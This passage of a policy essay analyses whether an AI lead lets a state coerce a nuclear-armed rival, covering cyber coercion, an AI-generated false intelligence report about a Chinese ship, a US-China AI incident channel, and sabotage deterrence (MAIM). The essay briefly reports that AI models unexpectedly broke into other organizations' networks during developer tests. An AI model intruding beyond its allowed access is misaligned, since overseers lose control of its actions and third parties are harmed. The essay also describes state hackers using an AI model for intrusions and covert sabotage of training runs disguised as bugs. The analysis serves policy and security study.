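| December 2023 | Gas stations | About 70 percent disabled again |
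| June 17, 2025 | Bank Sepah | Data reportedly erased, cash machines out of service |
| June 18, 2025 | Nobitex, a cryptocurrency exchange | $90 million destroyed |

The attackers tried to show that they were in control. They warned the emergency services before disabling the gas stations in 2021, and in 2023 they said they could have disabled every station but had chosen not to. Because the group claimed the attacks, its likely sponsor could send Iran a clear message without ever acknowledging a role.

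The operations still worked poorly as coercion. Iran had two years to protect its gas stations and failed, which is strong evidence of what hackers can do. But Iran kept its nuclear program and went on arming Israel's enemies, and Israel turned to airstrikes in June 2025. Iran also has no nuclear weapons, and neither do Georgia and Venezuela, where Bahrami and colleagues say cyber operations helped a much stronger attacker's troops.

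### China's substitutes for nuclear threats

Cyber weapons may look more attractive to a state that thinks its other threats are too weak or too drastic. The political scientist Fiona Cunningham argues in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025) that China has been in this position since the 1990s. China could not be sure that its conventional forces would win a war over Taiwan if the United States intervened. A threat to use nuclear weapons first would have contradicted its no-first-use pledge, and Washington might not have believed the threat.

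China therefore looked for what Cunningham calls strategic substitutes: cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons, and accurate conventional missiles. These can seriously damage an opponent without the near-certain ruin that comes with a nuclear strike. She traces China's interest in cyber and anti-satellite weapons largely to 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and Chinese leaders found they had little to threaten in return.

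Her account fits Volt Typhoon well, and it is a warning for an AI leader. Hacking lets the weaker side make a confrontation more damaging without spending much. The leader may have more to lose, because a country that runs its economy on AI depends heavily on data centers and the power and water they need.

### What AI changes

AI has made it much easier to find the software flaws that hackers exploit, and Bahrami and colleagues give several measures of this. In August 2025, automated systems in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found 86 percent of the flaws that the organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code, up from 37 percent a year earlier. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software without special tools. Some of the programs had already been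 through millions of hours of automated testing. Anthropic has since released considerably stronger models.

State hackers use AI tools too. In November 2025 Anthropic said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to find flaws, break in, steal passwords and copy out data. A separate Chinese campaign used Claude over nine months against Vietnamese phone companies and government databases.

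Bahrami and colleagues conclude that AI could turn cyberattacks into a serious means of coercion. They attribute most of cyber coercion's poor record to human limits, since a team of hackers can only watch so many networks and write so many exploits. An AI system could keep several routes into each target open at once and replace any that the owner closed. A state could then reveal one route to prove its ability without giving up the threat, because it would still have others.

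They also compare how fast an attacker can disable systems with how fast the victim can restore them. As an invented example, suppose hackers can disable 5 substations a day and engineers can repair 8, so no outage lasts long. If AI raises the attack rate to 20 and the repair rate to 12, the number out of action grows by 8 a day and reaches about 240 after a month, so the country as a whole is not recovering even though each outage is still reversible.

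Bahrami and colleagues accept that defenders have AI as well. The systems in DARPA's competition repaired 68 percent of the planted flaws, and in July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent helped get a flaw fixed within 48 hours, before criminals could use it. Bahrami and colleagues still expect attackers to keep the edge for now, because an attacker needs only one way in, can use AI without rules or audits, and faces companies that are slow to adopt new tools. That seems right for a small-town water utility but is less convincing for military networks, where a government can order repairs. Two of the researchers also work for a company that builds AI hacking agents, which is another reason for caution about their forecast.

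An AI leader would probably be ahead in both attack and defense, which matters more than whether attack or defense generally has the advantage. It could fix the flaws in its own software before its rival found them, while flaws in the rival's software remained open. That would help make the leader's threats believable, but not its promises, because a rival that had just seen its grid fail would have to trust the leader's hackers to leave its networks alone after it gave in.

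I also think the argument proves less than it seems to for pressure below the nuclear threshold. Cyberattacks have been safe to use partly because they do so little damage. A campaign that cut power to a rival's cities for weeks might well be coercive, but it would resemble bombing more than a trade dispute, and the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review treated attacks on civilian infrastructure as possible grounds for nuclear use. The rival would also have strong reason to find out who was responsible. The leader's safest attacks would still be too small to force a large concession.

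### When spying looks like preparation for war

Even an intrusion that does no damage can be dangerous if it is in a network that serves nuclear forces. Many command and warning systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, a problem that James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). American early-warning satellites, for example, would detect a nuclear attack but also help defend against conventional missiles. An enemy that attacked the satellites to get its conventional missiles through would also blind the United States to a nuclear strike.

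Hacking makes this worse because spying and sabotage begin the same way. Suppose an AI leader wants to know where a rival's conventional missiles are, and breaks into a network that also carries the rival's nuclear orders. The rival's engineers find code that may only copy messages, but whoever put it there could probably use the same access to block a launch order. The AI leader wants the information most during a crisis, and if the intrusion is discovered then, the rival's government may have to consider that somebody is preparing to disarm it.

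Several nuclear states treat attacks on these systems as possible grounds for nuclear use, so the AI leader could come close to a red line while believing it was only collecting intelligence.

Greater autonomy in cyber operations would add another source of confusion. *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, describes proposals for reducing the danger that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published in September 2026. Both belong to a long-running US-China dialogue on AI and security. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang wanted explicit red lines against autonomous attacks on nuclear command, protection for energy, finance and healthcare,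 and a common definition of "meaningful human control" so that both governments would mean the same thing by it.

These ideas are sensible, but the most important one, a promise to stay out of nuclear command, has drawbacks when nuclear and conventional forces share a network. Keeping it would also mean staying out of much of the rival's conventional command. An AI leader would lose some of its best intelligence, and its rival would have a reason to entangle the two systems further.

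The need for human control is already real. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases in which their models unexpectedly broke into other organizations' networks during internal tests. If a model did that to a Chinese military network, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the intrusion.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

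AI can also lead a state to act against a rival by mistake. On September 18, 2026, CNN published Lillis and Cohen's investigation, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. It described an intelligence report that had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

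According to a CNN story described in Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other. Forces began preparing to intercept the ship, but officials stopped the operation after they checked the underlying intelligence and learned how the analyst had produced the report.

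According to Menon's *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*, two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said that aircraft were already in the air. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying and did not identify the chatbot. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

One source said the episode "almost started a war", and Biddle writes that it could have led to human extinction, which is possible but unlikely. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China was furious but did not fight. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous, particularly if the crew had resisted, but there would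 still have been several chances to stop.

The *Yinhe* case also shows that false intelligence doesn't require AI, but AI adds speed and a professional finish. One analyst could quickly produce something that looked like the work of several people, and colleagues who would have questioned a rumor had less reason to question a report in the usual format. China would have seen a deliberate American act that looked much the same as a real attempt to put pressure on Beijing.

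### The AI safety channel

A week after CNN's story, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their summit in Washington to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits that would next meet by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments also promised to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

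The announcement left out most of the details, including which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said the two governments had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's statement referred only to "AI" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*).

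On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing the U.S.-China AI incident channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. He said it would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* points out that a week later, officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

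A working channel could help when neither side wants a confrontation. Washington could have used one to ask about the ship's cargo before sending aircraft, and either government could use it to warn that one of its models had escaped into the other's networks. But a channel only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

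The channel would be less useful against deliberate pressure and might even provide cover for it. A state that had attacked a rival's port could call to say that one of its AI systems had malfunctioned. If the rival wanted a reason not to retaliate, it might accept the excuse, much as Washington once kept quiet about the Soviet pilots in Korea. It would find the excuse harder to accept a second time, and a real accident after that would be much harder to explain.

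## Whether small gains could add up to a decisive advantage

States have mostly won limited gains by pressuring nuclear rivals, such as a suspended export rule or a few percentage points off a rival's growth. But an AI leader could apply every kind of pressure at once and keep it up for years. If the gains built on one another, the leader might end up with the decisive strategic advantage that nuclear weapons stop it from seizing in one move.

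### The case for accumulation

A leader can reinvest what it gains. If its AI companies win foreign customers, the revenue pays for data centers, which produce better models, which win more customers. Amodei also worries about a "runaway advantage", because each generation of AI can help build the next. Economic growth compounds too, and he thinks AI might allow sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. If the leader grew at 15 percent and its rival at 5, the leader's economy would double relative to the rival's in under eight years.

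Other gains are hard for the rival to reverse, since a country that runs its hospitals and tax office on the leader's AI can't easily switch. Smaller states have reason to side with whoever has better technology to share, and each one that sides with the leader leaves the rival with fewer customers and suppliers. The rival may object, but it could hardly make a credible threat of nuclear war over a smaller state's choice of AI provider.

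The best-known plan of this kind is the "entente strategy" in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off if they agreed to "give up competing with democracies" and accepted the same deal. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position when the Soviet Union fell. The plan, which he called his current guess, doesn't cover nuclear retaliation.

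Amodei has since changed parts of this position. In January 2026 he wrote that denying China chips could slow it by only a few years, because after that it would make its own. His June essay still called for a coalition that countries would want to join and would be worse off outside, but it stressed that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. It also compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. By September he thought AI was improving too fast to be safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that democracies slow down and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports cooperating with China on safety while keeping export controls, and insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

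Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* relies more on speed. In his account, the leader builds up computing power and talent, then turns them into military superiority within a few years rather than wearing its rival down over decades. He thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in 1991. He proposed that once it was clear the United States would win, it should offer to share the peaceful benefits of AI with China and promise not to interfere in its affairs, partly to prevent a last-ditch attempt at sabotage.

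*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it can overturn deterrence as well. Small economic and technological gains could plausibly add up to subnuclear dominance. For a strategic monopoly, the leader would also have to neutralize the rival's second strike, which no amount of market share does by itself.

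The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the race would be ruinous even for the winner. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he argues that the strategy goes against American security interests, mainly because nobody yet knows how to control the AI that the coalition would be racing to build.

### What slows accumulation

Each further gain may be worth less than the last. Amodei himself argued in 2024 that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, because experiments, factories and laws take time however clever the planner is. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how a small lead in models becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances should stop mattering. A better model can design a missile interceptor quickly, for example, but the leading country still has to build several thousand of them.

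Pressure can also reduce a rival's bargaining power only so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival starts with 100 units of bargaining power, 30 from its second-strike capability and 70 from trade, technology and allies. If the leader takes away half of the 70, the rival has 65 left. If the leader takes away all 70, the rival still has the 30 from its second-strike capability, which protects its territory and government.

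Technology also spreads to rivals. In a post on what the world might look like in 2028, Anthropic says Chinese models are close behind American ones because their developers are talented, export controls have loopholes, and the developers copy American models' outputs on a large scale. Anthropic competes with these developers and wants tighter controls, so it has reason to stress the loopholes and the copying. But any of the three would keep a leader's gains from lasting. A rival that can't copy a technology can find substitutes, as Japan partly did for Chinese rare earths, though that took a decade.

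Other countries may not join the stronger side either. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), the political scientist Stephen Walt studied alliances in the Middle East and found that states usually allied against whichever power threatened them most, though weak states were more likely to side with that power. Because these states responded to threats more than to strength alone, a leader that used its AI to bully other countries would probably gain fewer allies than one that sold the technology cheaply.

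The rival may also foresee where small demands lead. A target of salami tactics does best to treat the first demand as the start of the whole, and in this case the whole demand is published online. Amodei's September essay asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry condemned the essay within two days. A plan that openly ends with adversaries giving up competition makes it harder to present each new export control as a narrow technical measure. However, Amodei runs a company, not a government, and a ministry's complaint doesn't show that Chinese leaders fear for their survival.

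### Twenty small steps

Gains and risks both build up over a series of small steps. Suppose an AI leader takes 20 steps against a rival, and each removes 3 percent of the bargaining power the rival has left. The rival ends up with 0.97²⁰, or 54 percent, of what it started with. Suppose also that each step has a 2 percent chance of crossing a hidden red line, independently of the others. The chance that none of the 20 steps crosses one is 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent, so the chance of at least one crossing is 33 percent.

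A rival that keeps 54 percent of its bargaining power is far from helpless. If we roughly define helplessness as 10 percent, the leader needs 76 steps to reach it, and the chance of a crossing along the way rises to 78 percent. The table shows the results for other values of both numbers.

| Each step removes | Rival has left after 20 steps | Steps until it has 10% left | Chance of a crossing on the way, at 0.5% risk a step | At 2% | At 5% |
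|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 230 | 68% | 99% | over 99% |
| 3% | 54% | 76 | 32% | 78% | 98% |
| 5% | 36% | 45 | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| 10% | 12% | 22 | 10% | 36% | 68% |

The table seems to favor big steps, but a big step is also more likely to provoke the rival. If s is the share that each step removes and r is its risk, the chance of cutting the rival down to a fraction F of its original power without a crossing is roughly

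F^(r/s).

Smaller steps help the leader only if the risk of each step falls faster than its size, because the overall risk depends only on the ratio of the two. If steps of 1.5 percent carried a risk of 0.5 percent each, the chance of a crossing on the way to 10 percent would be 53 percent instead of 78 percent.

The rival might do no more in response to a crossing than cut off magnet supplies or sink a ship. If one crossing in ten led to nuclear use, the original 20 steps would carry about a 3 percent chance of nuclear use. That is still a large risk to take for gains that leave the rival with more than half its bargaining power.

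The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation, partly because the leader may be wrong about all the steps together. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the rival has no red line near any of the steps, and a 50 percent chance that each step carries a 4 percent risk of crossing one. The average risk on the first step is still 2 percent, but the chance of a crossing over 20 steps falls to 28 percent, because all the risk is concentrated in one of the two cases. If all 20 steps pass without incident, the leader should lower its estimate of the risk on the next one to about 1.2 percent.

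A leader can also learn which steps the rival minds most and avoid them, as Western governments tried to do when arming Ukraine. If learning cut the risk by a tenth after every step, the chance of a crossing over 20 steps would be 16 percent. But if the rival grew more alarmed and the risk rose by a tenth after every step, the chance would be 70 percent, and the last step alone would carry a 12 percent risk.

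The war in Ukraine gives some support to the lower figure, since Russia did not use nuclear weapons or openly attack NATO as the coalition's aid grew. But the coalition never came close to making Russia helpless. A rival with only a fifth of its bargaining power left has much more reason to be alarmed than one that has lost only a few percent, so the risk might well fall for a while and then rise.

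### Why a rival might act early

The scenario so far has the rival reacting to each step as it comes, but the rival might act sooner, for reasons the political scientist Robert Powell explained in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). When power is about to shift sharply, the side gaining power may sincerely promise not to exploit its new strength, but it will be free to break that promise once it is stronger. The weakening side may then prefer to fight while it still can, even if today's demand is small. Patell and Guest cite this as the standard account of how bargaining can fail even when neither side is mistaken about the other.

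Suppose an AI leader and its rival divide influence worth 100, and the rival now holds 60. If nothing interrupts the leader's AI program, the rival expects to end up with 20. It could sabotage the program, with a 50 percent chance of keeping its 60. The retaliation and damage would cost each side 15. The rival's expected result from sabotage is

0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 − 15 = 25,

which beats 20. It should act, even if the leader's only demand this month is a seat on a standards committee.

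Both would do better with a deal. If the leader promised to stop at 60 and kept its word, the rival would get 40 instead of 25, and the leader would get 60 instead of the 45 it could expect after an attack. But once the rival was weak, the leader could break its promise and take 80. A rival that was sure this would happen would ignore the offer, leaving both worse off than under the deal.

The danger of nuclear war, however, gives the rival a reason to wait. If sabotage also carried a 10 percent chance of a nuclear war that left the rival worse off by another 100, the expected result of sabotage would fall to 15, and the rival would do better to wait. Nuclear weapons can therefore discourage the weaker side from acting early, as well as the stronger side from pushing too hard. This helps the leader, provided the rival expects to keep something worth having.

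### The AI lead as a threat in itself

If the commitment problem is serious enough, the rival may treat the leader's AI program as a threat to a vital interest before the leader has demanded anything. The best attempt to estimate how likely this is comes from Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The paper considers a scenario in which the United States develops artificial superintelligence (ASI) alone. It breaks the argument that China would stop the United States into three claims, each assuming the previous ones are true.

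| Claim | Delaney's probability | A main objection |
|---|---|---|
| China expects that its government will fall, or that it will cease to be a great power | About 70% | Even ASI may struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence |
| China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | About 60% | China would fear retaliation, and no event clearly marks the moment to act |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | Washington may think China is bluffing, or move its AI underground |

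Multiplying these together gives about 25 percent. The same numbers imply a 42 percent chance that China carries out damaging attacks, and a 17 percent chance that it does so and the United States presses on. That last outcome is the most dangerous, and it is more likely than one would want. The estimates are one researcher's judgments about unprecedented events, so they are more useful for locating disagreements than for forecasting.

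There is good reason to question the 70 percent. If China's second strike is safe, its government can survive even if the country is much poorer and less advanced than the United States, so it has less need to gamble. Delaney also notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might not see a threat until late. But he expects Chinese spies to learn a lot about American AI projects, and officials to take the danger more seriously as AI's effects become visible.

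The 60 percent figure for an attack depends heavily on whether China can tell when to act. Delaney points out that the United States could add computing power in small steps, so that no single data center or training run looks decisive. He replies that vague red lines can also deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is more careful than it would be if NATO countries never fired.

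*Superintelligence Strategy* is more confident that rivals would act. It argues that the AI powers already live under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project. They could start with spying, then have insiders or hackers secretly sabotage a model's training. Training runs are unpredictable enough that the developer might blame ordinary bugs. If that failed, rivals could attack a data center's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, the building itself. Burying the data center would be a poor defense, since the paper estimates that construction would take three to five times as long, and rivals could attack before it was finished.

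A threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a nuclear one, because a state can carry it out with much less harm to itself. Sabotage would also suit a slow accumulation of small gains, since a rival could respond to one new export control by spoiling one training run.

But sabotage mostly causes delay. A developer can restart a spoiled training run, and a leader with many data centers can keep working after losing one. The attacker also has to expect retaliation in kind, which may hurt it more if it has fewer chips. The historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* are weaker than they look. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States carried out neither attack and let both hostile governments develop nuclear weapons.

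AI has advanced a great deal since the paper appeared in 2025, and no state is publicly known to have disabled a rival's leading project. This isn't strong evidence against MAIM, because successful sabotage might stay secret. But it suggests that a large American lead in computing power hasn't yet frightened China into drastic action.

### Slow and fast AI progress

The twenty-step example also leaves out recovery. Suppose the leader takes one step every three months, and between steps the rival regains a tenth of all the bargaining power it has lost by finding new suppliers or copying the technology. However many steps the leader takes, the rival keeps at least about 76 percent of its original bargaining power.

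If fast AI progress lets the leader take steps ten times as often while the rival's factories and ministries work at their old speed, the rival falls toward 26 percent. If AI also made the rival's recovery ten times faster, it would be back above 76 percent. The outcome depends on how much faster the leader moves than the rival adapts.

Fast progress is no longer a remote possibility. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Hendrycks and his co-authors calculate that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. At that speed, a seven-month gap between Chinese and American models would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace, provided that Chinese developers followed the same path seven months later. If they lacked the chips to automate their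 own research, the gap would be wider.

A rival seven months behind would still have very good AI, which would speed up some kinds of adaptation. It could rewrite software that depends on the leader's systems or patch its own networks, but it couldn't build a chip factory or a rare-earth refinery nearly as fast. The leader faces similar limits in turning clever designs into ships and interceptors, which gives the rival some extra time to adapt militarily.

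The rival also has to notice what is happening. Delaney thinks that if AI took off over months or years, China would probably have time to see it and respond. A sudden jump might take China by surprise, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive advantage.

On Powell's argument, the faster power shifts, the more a rival loses by waiting. If progress is slow, a rival can wait, because it has years to replace the leader's chips and court the leader's allies. If progress is fast, a government that expects its position to collapse within eighteen months, and isn't sure how good its information is, may act on the worst case. A rival therefore has the most reason to stop small gains by force when they could add up quickly enough to be decisive.

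### Whether promises could keep a rival from acting

The obvious remedy is for the leader to convince its rivals that it won't use its advantage to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* is the fullest study of how the United States might do this. In it, Patell and Guest call actions that threaten another country's survival "trampling", and ask what would make a promise not to trample believable.

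Ordinary signals of good faith work badly. A government could spend a great deal on a peaceful gesture, but an aggressive government would spend as much, because it has even more to gain from keeping its rivals calm until it has won. A public promise puts a state's reputation at stake, but the state may not care much about its reputation once it dominates the world. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people making the promise may change their minds or lose office, so the rival has to trust their successors too.

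A promise is stronger if the leader would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. In the earlier example, the leader could gain 20 by breaking the deal, so it would have to forfeit more than 20. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. They also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and systems that would automatically disable important American assets after an American first strike. They admit that all of these ideas are far outside current policy and that some depend on technology nobody has. A loss that looks huge today might also be trivial to a country that AI had made ten times richer.

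Their nearer-term measures are more modest:

- Regular diplomacy, to keep showing that American aims haven't changed.
- Writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that tell AI models how to behave.
- Giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action.
- Appointing officials with a record of restraint.

The AI dialogue that China and the United States agreed to in September could help with the first of these. None of the measures would bind a determined president, and Patell and Guest don't claim otherwise. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would constrain it once it had a decisive advantage.

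That may set the bar too high, though. Patell and Guest argue that a promise doesn't need to be certain if the rival is also unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States would abuse it. The earlier numbers support this. Sabotage was worth 25 to the rival, a kept promise 40 and a broken one 20, so the rival does better to trust the leader if it sees more than a 25 percent chance that the leader will keep its word. But if sabotage had an 80 percent chance of working, it would be worth 37, and the rival would need to be 85 percent sure. Weak assurances may therefore be enough for a rival with poor alternatives, but one that knows how to switch off the leader's data centers would need much stronger ones.

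Patell and Guest's promise also covers only threats to a country's survival, so the leader would still be free to use sanctions, chip controls and most of the other pressure that nuclear rivals have put up with. In principle, this suits a leader well, since it could promise to leave the rival's government and territory alone while bargaining hard over everything else.

In practice, accumulated pressure weakens the promise, because a rival with fewer chips, allies and customers is less able to punish the leader for breaking it. Amodei's current position has the same difficulty, since he asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States tries to keep China behind. A leader could ease the problem by leaving its rival's second-strike forces alone and letting the rival see that it is doing so. It would have to stop developing some of the missile defenses and submarine-hunting systems that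 AI had made affordable, and so give up its only route from subnuclear dominance to a strategic monopoly.
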